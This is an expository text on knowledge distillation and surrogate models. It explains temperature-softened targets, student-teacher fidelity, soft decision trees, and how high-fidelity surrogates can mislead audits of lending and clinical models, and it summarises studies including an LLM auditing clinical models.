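The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the lender's teacher is a network with three classes, and gives an applicant scores of 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0. At temperature 4 the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Dividing each by its total gives these probabilities, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding:

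| | Repaid | Repaid late | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Probability at temperature 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The student learns by minimising a sum of two parts. If $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the true class, the loss for one applicant is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl[-\log q_y(1)\bigr] \;+\; \alpha\,T^2\,\Bigl[-\sum_c p_c(T)\,\log q_c(T)\Bigr].$$

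The first part is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the student gives the true class a higher probability. The second part is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second part contributes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the loss doesn't depend on the true classes. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the second part by a factor of about $T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$ keeps the two parts in balance. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

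Suppose the student gives the same applicant scores of 4, 0 and 2, and the applicant did repay. Like the teacher, it gives repayment a probability of 0.87, so the first part of the loss is the same for both. But it wrongly ranks default above late repayment. This error raises the second part above its minimum by 0.20 at temperature 1 and by 0.97, nearly five times as much, at temperature 4, so training at the higher temperature pushes the student much more strongly towards the correct order.

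### What the softer targets add

A true class records only which answer is right, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right. Hinton and colleagues give the example of two handwritten 2s. The teacher might give the first a one in a million chance of being a 3 and a one in a billion chance of being a 7, and reverse these probabilities for the second. At temperature 1, these probabilities hardly affect training. At temperature 20, the first image's probabilities for 3 and 7 become about 50 and 35 per cent as large as its probability for 2, and the student can learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

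"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's outputs at temperature 20, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network had no regularisation when it trained alone, while the large one was heavily regularised and had seen shifted copies of the images.

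A second experiment is better evidence that the teacher's probabilities carry information. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, and 996 after they adjusted a number that sets how readily it predicts "3". They chose the adjustment using the test images, so the second figure is a little optimistic. The student can only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.

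### Soft decision trees

A student can also have a different form from its teacher. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, wanted a replacement whose decisions people could follow. In a soft tree, node $i$ does not test a single feature but computes a weighted sum of all of them, and sends the case right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)}},$$

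where the weights $w_i$ form the node's filter, $b_i$ is a constant and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree multiplies the branch probabilities along each path and answers with the leaf whose path is most probable. Because small changes in the weights change these probabilities smoothly, Frosst and Hinton could fix the size of the tree and train all its nodes at once, as one trains a network. They also penalised nodes that sent almost every case the same way, since training otherwise tended to get stuck there.

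On MNIST, they compared the network with soft trees of depth eight:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.21% |
| Soft tree trained on the true classes | 94.45% |
| Soft tree trained on the true classes and the network's outputs | 96.76% |

Training the tree on the network's outputs closed about half of the gap in accuracy between them. Frosst and Hinton don't report the distilled tree's fidelity, but it can be bounded from the error rates. The network is wrong on 0.79 per cent of the images and the tree on 3.24 per cent, so they must disagree on between 2.45 and 4.03 per cent. Distillation closed less of the gap on a dataset of printed letters, where it raised a soft tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent, while the teachers reached 95.9 per cent.

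A tree of depth eight has 255 nodes with filters. A digit image has 784 pixels, so even the eight filters along one path contain 6,272 weights, too many for anyone to work out a prediction by hand. Frosst and Hinton instead display each filter as a picture, which makes some of them interpretable. In a smaller tree, one node near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places where the open ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. For the game Connect4, the first filter separates positions with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre. Filters near the top of a digit tree are harder to interpret because they have to divide ten digits at once.

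Unlike most explanations of a network, the path gives an exact account of how the tree reached its answer. But for tabular data there is no picture to look at. If the lender used a soft tree with 40 features, each node would be a formula with 40 weights, and an officer would have to follow eight of these formulas to explain one refusal. Frosst and Hinton did not test whether people understood their trees. Furlanello and colleagues complain more generally that researchers who distil networks into trees often don't define what they mean by interpretability.

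### How often students match their teachers

Furlanello and colleagues used distillation to train students of the same design and size as their teachers, on both the true classes and the teachers' outputs. The students made fewer errors than their teachers on image and language tasks. This implies that they had not copied their teachers exactly, since a perfect copy would make the same mistakes.

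Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how closely students copy their teachers. In their main experiments, students learned only from the teacher's outputs ($\alpha = 1$), so training on the true classes could not cause disagreement. In an easy case, they trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits to about 85 per cent accuracy, then distilled it into a network with the same architecture using hundreds of thousands of other images. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 per cent of test images.

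They then tried ResNet-56, a much larger image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The student had the same design as its teacher, so it could in principle have copied it perfectly, but fidelity stayed below 80 per cent even after they added 50,000 artificial images to the student's training data. The student had started out more accurate than its teacher, so its accuracy fell as the added images raised its fidelity. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than any single one, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

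They found similar gaps on film reviews from IMDB, which a network had to classify as positive or negative, and on ImageNet photographs. In every row, the student is one network with the same design as the networks in the teacher.

| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
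| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

In the first row, the accuracies differ by only one point, but the models disagree on 13.5 per cent of the reviews. Since there are only two classes, the student is right and the teacher wrong on about 7.3 per cent of the reviews, and the reverse is true for 6.3 per cent. The teacher misclassifies 20.6 per cent of the reviews, and the student classifies about a third of those correctly.

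Even these fidelities overstate how much the students copied, because two accurate models agree on many inputs whether or not one learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by training other students on a different teacher. In many cases, those students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own students did.

### Too little data or difficult optimisation

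Stanton and colleagues first ruled out some simpler explanations for the low fidelity. Larger students were only slightly more faithful, and another type of image network also had low fidelity. They then tested two explanations in detail. The training data may include too few of the teacher's answers to determine how the teacher behaves elsewhere, or training may fail to find a student that matches even those answers.

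To test the first explanation, they varied the data. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, ordinary flips and shifts of the training images gave a fidelity of 84.5 per cent at temperature 4. Blending pairs of images, the best of many elaborate alternatives, gave 86 per cent. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs lowered fidelity. They also split the training images in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on either half or on both. Students distilled on the other half had higher fidelity but lower accuracy than those distilled on the teacher's half, and no student exceeded about 85 per cent fidelity. More or fresher data therefore improved fidelity only a little.

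To test the second explanation, they measured how often the student and teacher agreed on the images the student had trained on. A student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 95 per cent of these images when they included 50,000 artificial ones, and on about 60 per cent when the images were heavily rotated, flipped and recoloured. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement was 79 per cent after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83 per cent after 5,000.

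The teacher's own weights were known to be a perfect solution for this network, so students were started at different points between random weights and the teacher's. Students that began up to a quarter of the way towards the teacher ended in a different, worse solution. Those that began at least three-eighths of the way ended up agreeing with the teacher almost completely. Starting a student from the teacher's initial, untrained weights did not help.

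Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimisation is a root cause. Their evidence is strong where students fail to match the teacher on the training data, but optimisation doesn't explain every result. When they used only ordinary flips and shifts, ResNet-56 students agreed with the teacher almost perfectly on the training images but still disagreed on about 15 per cent of the test images. In those cases, the training images must not have been enough to determine how the teacher behaves on other images. Students trained on the heavily altered images agreed with the teacher least in training, but agreed with it more on the test images than students trained on some easier data. More varied data shows the student more of the teacher's behaviour, but also makes the teacher harder to match in training.

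*Why does Knowledge Distillation Work?* (2024) disputes that low fidelity is a fault. It reports that stronger alterations to the images make the teachers in an ensemble attend to different parts of each image, and that students then overfit less while matching their teachers less closely. This view is reasonable if the student is to replace its teacher, but low fidelity is still a problem for someone who wants to use the student to explain the teacher.

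### Small language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared distillation with ordinary training on the same data for 19 tasks. The students were language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and the teachers had up to 14 billion. In the Qwen family, distillation improved mathematics results by 10.4 per cent for the smallest student, 7.5 and 5.4 per cent for students with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and only 0.2 per cent for the largest. The largest teacher was not always the best, and a teacher that had not been trained on the task could lower a student's results by up to 40 per cent.

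Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, which is fidelity as defined here. On six sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between this agreement and the student's performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09, and only two of the six correlations were statistically significant. None of the correlations on eight commonsense tasks was significant. A negative correlation is surprising, since a student that becomes more accurate should usually agree more with an accurate teacher. One possible reason is that "performance" here means the gain from distillation rather than the student's final accuracy, as it does where they discuss their other correlations. The results would then show only that the students that gained most were not the ones that agreed most with their teachers.

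A student may also reach the teacher's answer through different reasoning. Ramesh and colleagues measured the similarity between students' and teachers' written reasoning, which they call "fidelity", using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Distillation made the reasoning more similar, but similarity was almost unrelated to performance. Word overlap is a crude measure because the same calculation can be written out in different words. A second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same ranking, but it also doesn't check whether the individual steps match.

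### Distillation as regularisation

If students improve without becoming copies of their teachers, something other than copying must account for part of the gain. Ba and Caruana had already suggested that learning from a teacher acts as regularisation, because their single-layer students overfitted less. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) tested this idea with more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text.

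They compared each distilled student with two controls. The first trained on the true classes alone, from the same starting weights as the teacher but with the data in a different order. The second used the distillation loss with a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability, which penalises overconfidence but provides no information about the task. The table shows results for one teacher per task, with the real teacher weighted at $\alpha = 0.9$ and the fake one at 0.1. The students had the same design as their teachers except in the last row, where the student was smaller.

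| Task | Fidelity: no teacher | Fidelity: real teacher | Fidelity: fake teacher | Accuracy: no teacher | Accuracy: real teacher | Accuracy: fake teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Spoken commands | 85.6% | 88.6% | 87.5% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Small photographs, altered in the teacher's training | 80.4% | 86.4% | 80.5% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
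| Next letter in Shakespeare | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 57.4% | 58.1% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet | 73.6% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

On the first three tasks, the fake teacher produced the most accurate students, so distillation can raise accuracy without passing on anything the teacher has learned. But regularisation doesn't explain everything, because the real teacher was better for text and for the smaller ImageNet student, the case closest to how engineers normally use distillation. Hinton and colleagues' student also could not have learned to recognise 3s from a fake teacher. Ramesh and colleagues found that adding a lot of random noise to a teacher's scores reduced one student's accuracy from 56 to 6 per cent, so the content of a teacher's outputs can do harm.

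When students did become more like their teachers, they mainly copied mistakes. On the Shakespeare task, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only a little over 2 where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety problem. They also showed that a student can learn a specific error they had planted in its teacher.

The imbalance is partly to be expected, because separately trained models already agree with the teacher on most inputs that it gets right. Suppose a control model agrees with the teacher on 95 per cent of the teacher's correct answers and 50 per cent of its mistakes. If distillation halved the disagreement in both groups, agreement would rise by 2.5 percentage points on the correct answers and 25 on the mistakes, even though the proportional effect was the same. A lender that replaces its forest with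 a student should still expect to keep some of the forest's errors that a separately trained model would have avoided.

### Using a student to describe its teacher

Copying the teacher's errors makes a student worse as a replacement but better as a surrogate, as Zhou's dilemma implies. A student's accuracy therefore does not show how well it describes its teacher.

Fidelity is the right measure for this purpose, but it should be compared with that of a similar model trained without the teacher. On the spoken commands, the distilled network's fidelity was 88.6 per cent, only three points above the 85.6 per cent reached by a network with no teacher. If the lender distils its forest into a small tree with a fidelity of 94 per cent, it could train a tree of the same size on the true outcomes and measure how often that tree agrees with the forest. If they agree 93 per cent of the time, the distilled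 tree has learned little that is peculiar to the forest, and most of its agreement comes from both models predicting loan repayments reasonably well.

These experiments concern neural networks, so the optimisation difficulty may not apply to a tree grown one split at a time. If a small tree disagrees with a forest, the more likely reason is that it has too few leaves. But the choice of targets matters for any kind of student. Stanton and colleagues found that adding the true classes to the loss could make a student more accurate when it had the same design as its teacher, but did not consistently improve fidelity. When the teacher was an ensemble, it usually reduced both accuracy and fidelity. A lender that wants a description of its forest should therefore leave the true outcomes out of the student's training, even if it would include them when training a replacement.

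## How surrogates with high fidelity can mislead

The lender's tree has a fidelity of 94 per cent, so it mostly agrees with the forest. People who read the tree usually draw further conclusions from it. They may infer which features the forest uses, how the forest treats a particular group, or what a declined applicant should change. Any of these conclusions can be wrong despite the high fidelity, and readers may not notice. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research showing that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

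### The same predictions from different features

Suppose the forest uses a dozen measures of debt to decline 20 per cent of applicants, and ignores how many credit cards they have. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the applicants it declines have more than three cards, compared with 5 per cent of those it approves. A tree with a single split that declines anyone with more than three cards has a fidelity of 95 per cent. A declined applicant who reads this tree might cancel two cards and apply again, but the forest would still decline them because their debts are the same.

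Hemker and colleagues call this a problem of alignment. A surrogate learns only from the original's predictions, so when features are correlated, it may use different ones from the original. If the forest used a single measure of debt, CART would probably find it. The mistake is more likely when the forest combines many related features and the surrogate can use only a few, because a feature that the forest doesn't use may summarise the others better than any one of them does.

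Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a disputed case. COMPAS, the source of the risk scores in the dataset of that name, is a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear formula that fits a curved effect of age badly can use race to make up part of the difference. (Even if Rudin is right, a score that relies on criminal history can still affect racial groups very differently.)

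Hemker and colleagues measure alignment by comparing two rankings of the features, one by their importance in the extracted rules and one by their importance in the network. For the network they combine the results of LIME and SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the features. If $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ features that the two rankings have in common, the score is

$$(1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d,$$

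where $p$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weight falls further down the list. If one ranking begins with debt, income and missed payments, and the other with cards, income and debt, then $A_1 = 0$, $A_2 = 1/2$ and $A_3 = 2/3$. The rules from CGX scored 10 to 20 per cent higher than those from ECLAIRE. The weakness of this test is that LIME and SHAP only estimate what the network relies on, and different explanation methods can contradict each other about the same prediction.

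The lender can test a single feature more directly. If it shuffles the numbers of cards among the applicants and changes nothing else, the forest's predictions stay the same, which shows that the forest ignores cards. The same shuffle lowers the tree's fidelity from 95 to about 66 per cent. Shuffling also produces some implausible applicants, so if the forest's predictions had changed slightly, the change might have reflected how it treats those applicants.

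### Fidelity in other groups and populations

Fidelity is an average over a particular set of inputs. Suppose the tree agrees with the forest on 97 per cent of returning borrowers and 82 per cent of first-time borrowers. If 80 per cent of applicants are returning borrowers, the tree's fidelity is 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 82 = 94 per cent. If the lender then advertises to first-time borrowers until they make up half of its applicants, fidelity falls to 89.5 per cent, although neither model has changed. It can fall further if the new applicants are unlike anyone in the old data.

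Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how much fidelity varies between groups. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets. As global surrogates for each model, they fitted a small decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows how far fidelity in the worst-served group fell below the average when the original model was a neural network.

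| Prediction | Groups | Shortfall of additive model | Shortfall of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 13.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |

The gap was serious only for the bar exam, so large differences between groups are not inevitable. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest, and a lender could not have guessed which group to check. LIME's local surrogates fell short by up to 21.4 points, also on the bar exam.

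Differences between groups matter especially when somebody uses a surrogate to judge whether a model is fair. One common measure of fairness is the difference between two groups' approval rates. Let $e_A$ be the surrogate's approval rate in group A minus the original's, and define $e_B$ in the same way for group B. Then

$$\text{surrogate's difference} = \text{original's difference} + (e_A - e_B).$$

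Suppose group A makes up 90 per cent of applicants, and the forest approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. The tree matches the forest on every applicant in group A but approves an additional 10 per cent of group B. Its fidelity is 99 per cent, yet the gap between the groups' approval rates is 10 percentage points under the tree and 20 under the forest. If the tree's errors in group B had been split equally between extra approvals and extra rejections, the gap would have been correct. An auditor should therefore check the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

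Someone can also make a surrogate look reassuring when the model it describes is not. Readers have trouble noticing this because a simple explanation can itself seem fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a study by Lünich and Keller in which students rated simplified decision trees as fairer than explanations of a complex model, even when the decisions were equally biased.

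Balagopalan and colleagues tried to close the gaps by giving every group the same number of examples in the tree's training data, which did little on most datasets. Training the original network to treat racial groups more equally worked better on the bar exam data, reducing the average gap in the tree's fidelity from 7.4 points to 0.8. But it made the network's predictions worse and changed the model the surrogate was supposed to describe.

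The more dependable remedy is to measure fidelity separately in each group and keep measuring it. This takes the lender little work, because it can run both models on last month's applications and refit the tree if agreement has dropped.

### A different tree from each sample

When two candidate splits are almost equally good, a slightly different sample can change which one is chosen, and everything below that split may then change too. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a random forest on data from 569 breast tumours and kept it fixed. In each of 100 repetitions, they generated candidate trees with a depth of up to three and chose the one that best matched the forest on 1,000 new synthetic cases. They counted two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same places, even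 if the thresholds differed.

The most common tree appeared in only 11 of the 100 repetitions. It split first on the radius of the largest cell nuclei and then on their perimeter, while one of the two next most common trees split on perimeter first. Radius and perimeter carry almost the same information about a roughly round nucleus, so the forest's predictions do little to determine which one the tree uses. On a dataset of mammograms, where the features overlap less, the most common tree appeared 44 times.

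The remedy is to label more invented cases. Suppose one tree's average loss (its disagreement with the forest) is lower than a rival's by $d$ on a sample of $n$ cases, and that the difference in loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from case to case. If somebody repeats the comparison on a fresh sample, the new difference will vary around $d$ with a variance of about $2\sigma^2/n$. The factor of two is there because both samples are subject to chance. To keep the probability that the rival wins next time below $\alpha$, the lender needs

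$$n > \frac{2\,z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a probability of 5 per cent. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $d = 0.01$, about 4,900 cases are enough. If the trees are ten times closer, with $d = 0.001$, the lender needs about 490,000.

Zhou and colleagues add up this probability over all the rivals and keep generating cases until the total is below 5 per cent or the sample reaches 100,000. This procedure produced the same tree in 94 of 100 repetitions on the breast tumours and in all 100 on the mammograms. It also raised the share of the most common short ordered rule list on the mammograms from 21 to 94 per cent. Deeper trees are harder to stabilise because there are many more of them and the best ones differ less.

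A larger sample makes the procedure choose the same tree each time, but another tree may describe the forest almost as well. A lender might learn more from seeing both, since a feature that appears in only one is probably replaceable. The procedure also doesn't make the forest itself stable, and the forest would have been different if the lender had trained it on other loans. CGX offers a narrower kind of stability. It gives identical rules when rerun on the same network and data, but new data can still change them.

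*Approximation Trees* (2018) points out that instability matters less when the tree replaces the forest. The tree then makes the decisions, so it accurately describes how the lender reaches them, even if chance partly determined its form. If the forest still makes the decisions, a split that is there by chance may mislead readers about the forest.

### Finding the leaves that are wrong

An average fidelity of 94 per cent could mean that the tree disagrees with the forest on 6 per cent of applicants in every leaf, or that it agrees on every applicant in most leaves but only about half in one. The obvious solution is to report fidelity for each leaf. If 50 training applicants reach a leaf that predicts approval and the forest approves 48 of them, the leaf's estimated fidelity is 96 per cent. *ReasonX* treats a leaf's confidence this way.

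These estimates are usually too high, because the algorithm chose the splits to separate exactly those applicants. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, fitted trees to the predictions of neural networks on 25 datasets. On average, the leaves' estimates exceeded the fidelity measured on new cases by six percentage points. On a dataset of sonar signals, where the tree's fidelity was only about 72 per cent, the estimates were 19 points too high.

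Johansson and colleagues correct the estimates with a method called Venn-Abers calibration, which uses cases that were not used to grow the tree. Suppose 40 of these calibration applicants reach a leaf and the forest approves 36 of them. When a new applicant reaches the leaf, the method calculates the approval rate twice, first as if the forest had declined the new applicant (36/41, or 0.88) and then as if it had approved (37/41, or 0.90). The leaf's fidelity is then an interval from 0.88 to 0.90. If only four calibration applicants had reached the leaf and the forest had approved three, the interval would run from 0.60 (3/5) to 0.80 (4/5). A wide interval therefore indicates that there is little evidence about that leaf.

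The full method also keeps the leaves' estimates in the same order as their approval rates in the training data. Where the approval rates in the calibration data break that order, it pools the neighbouring leaves and gives them a common estimate. This prevents a leaf with very few calibration cases from getting an extreme estimate by chance.

After calibration, the average error across the 25 datasets was less than one point, on the cautious side. Johansson and colleagues set aside a third of the training data for calibration, but the resulting trees had an average fidelity of 88.2 per cent, almost the same as the 88.3 per cent for trees fitted to all the training data.

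They also applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks an enzyme involved in breaking down drugs. The network had learned from 12,665 molecules, described by features such as LogP, which is low for molecules that dissolve easily in water. Three of the tree's leaves show how much fidelity can vary:

| Conditions | What the tree predicts | Interval for fidelity |
|---|---|---|
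| LogP at most 1.2 | Does not block the enzyme | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LogP above 4.1, and four conditions on the molecule's structure | Blocks the enzyme | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| LogP above 2.5, and between 47 and 56 per cent of carbon atoms with a certain type of bonding | Undecided | 0.45 to 0.66 |

A chemist can check the first two rules against existing knowledge, and knows to draw no conclusion from the third.

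A leaf's fidelity interval applies to everyone in the leaf taken together, so Johansson and colleagues go too far when they write that a user would always know exactly how well the tree approximates the network "for every instance". If a leaf contains 90 returning borrowers and 10 first-time borrowers, the tree could match the network for 95 per cent of them overall but for only 50 per cent of the first-time borrowers. The intervals also rely on new applicants resembling the calibration cases. Calibration does not detect misaligned features, because the tree that splits on credit cards would receive high and correct fidelity estimates. A user who needs certainty about every input needs a functionally identical rewriting of the model that is short enough to read.

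### Rudin's objection

Rudin argues more generally that explanations "must be wrong." If a surrogate matched its original perfectly, people could use it and throw the original away, so a surrogate that differs from its original must be wrong about some cases. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity disagrees with the original on a tenth of cases, and a person who cannot tell which tenth has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, should use models that people can read in the first place.

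Much of the argument depends on such models losing little accuracy. Rudin reports that simple and complex models often do not differ significantly in performance on tabular data with meaningful features. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved predictions more than changing algorithms did.

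Rudin also argues that opaque models cause practical problems that a surrogate does not solve. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but some may not know this, and they would see the omission if they could read the model.

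### Replies to the objection

A surrogate can have perfect fidelity, since Vidal and Ferry discuss surrogates that are functionally identical to the original model, but this doesn't weaken Rudin's argument much. If the exact surrogate is short, the lender might as well use it to make the decisions, as Rudin recommends, and a surrogate with hundreds of leaves doesn't explain much.

The lender has both models, so it can see when they give an applicant different classes and can refuse to use the tree as an explanation in those cases. The claim that nobody can tell which tenth of the explanations is wrong is therefore also too strong. But comparing the classes does not reveal an explanation that gives the right class for the wrong reason. Rudin makes this point too, and it is the stronger half of the objection because no improvement in fidelity removes the problem.

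Others reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that human experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements, yet people still rely on those explanations. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced it than when they saw only its prediction. The explanations helped the radiologists follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs.

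Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge contrary results. In one study, explanations made people rely more on the machine without checking, and in another, teams performed worse with explanations than without them. The radiology result also concerns highlighted images rather than surrogate trees. Still, the reply seems right for a doctor who can compare the explanation with the X-ray and form an independent opinion. It is much weaker for a lender that owes a declined applicant the actual reason, because the applicant cannot check the explanation.

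*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that scientists should refine and test explanations of finished models instead of abandoning them. Researchers can learn something even from a model that relies on a misleading feature, if they interpret it properly. This is reasonable in research, where they can test a false lead with another experiment before anyone acts on it.

Even a perfect explanation of a model may not explain the outcomes it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that one check compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes and a separate check compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way as the world produces the outcomes. If a forest predicts defaults accurately, and an explanation correctly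 identifies the number of credit cards as its main feature, it doesn't follow that cancelling cards prevents default. Oh and Jin accept that the explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but only theory or an experiment on borrowers can support it.

Rudin's advice is most convincing for an organisation that builds its own model from tabular data. Such an organisation should at least train a readable model as well and compare the two. The advice is less convincing where a readable model is much less accurate, as with the speech recordings in the tree-regularisation experiments. It is little use to a regulator or patient group that can query a hospital's model but cannot replace it.

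### A language model as auditor

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an outsider of this kind could find a model's faults through queries alone. They used records of 19,435 stroke patients from a trial, with 25 features such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained four types of model (logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network and an additive model with some interactions between features) to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency on others.

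They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as patients who met two or three particular conditions. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest contained a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. Most of the flaws were large. The subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk) by 1, which turns a risk of 50 per cent into 27 per cent.

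The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and request predictions for any patients it invented, but it could not see the models' internals. Its instructions listed the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. It audited each of the 32 models three times, and a program scored the answers using rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

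It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on one model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the weakest effect they reversed. The three audits of each model always agreed, so in effect it found the flaw in 23 of 24 models. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws caught all 24, but they knew which flaws to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

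The language model also wrote a surrogate for each classifier, as a formula for the log-odds. On new patients, these formulas matched the classifiers with an average $R^2$ of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate fitted by an analyst. But their median length was 128 terms, about three times the analyst's 42. A longer formula can usually fit better, so the comparison does not show that the language model was better at describing a classifier concisely. No doctor could take in 128 terms at a glance, though a program can use such a formula to check specific claims about the classifier.

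The number of false alarms would be the main difficulty for a human reader. The audits reported 1,132 problems. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 60 per cent of those failed its test. Most of the failures were real features of the model but smaller than the test required. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The audits listed an average of 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones. But the planted flaw was first on the list in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. A program could also use queries to check each reported problem and remove many of the false alarms before anyone reads the list.

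The experiment also supports Oh and Jin's warning. The language model listed 601 relationships in the clean models that were not established medical knowledge. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of features. The formulas described the models accurately, but much of what the models had learned beyond the known risk factors was noise.

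The results give Rudin some support on accuracy. The logistic regressions had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes on later patients, and no other model did better. They included curves for age, blood pressure and delay, which made them more complex than a three-rule list, but a statistician could read them.

### Surrogates for language models

Researchers can examine the internals of language models with published weights, but companies keep the weights of most widely used models secret. Researchers may therefore study an open model and assume that the findings apply to a closed one. The open model then serves as a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to the closed model's predictions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

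Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, each with a short passage. For every question, they recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", in log-odds. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds to measure how much the model's answer depended on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation ($r^2$) between the two sets of log-odds and between the two sets of changes.

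| Median agreement between two models ($r^2$) | Predictions | Importance of the deleted text |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one sentence at a time | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.72 | 0.17 |

Models that agreed on the answers often disagreed about which parts of the text mattered. This pattern appeared in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven experimental settings. Repeated measurements of the same models agreed with an $r^2$ of at least 0.91, so measurement noise alone does not explain the disagreement about sentences.

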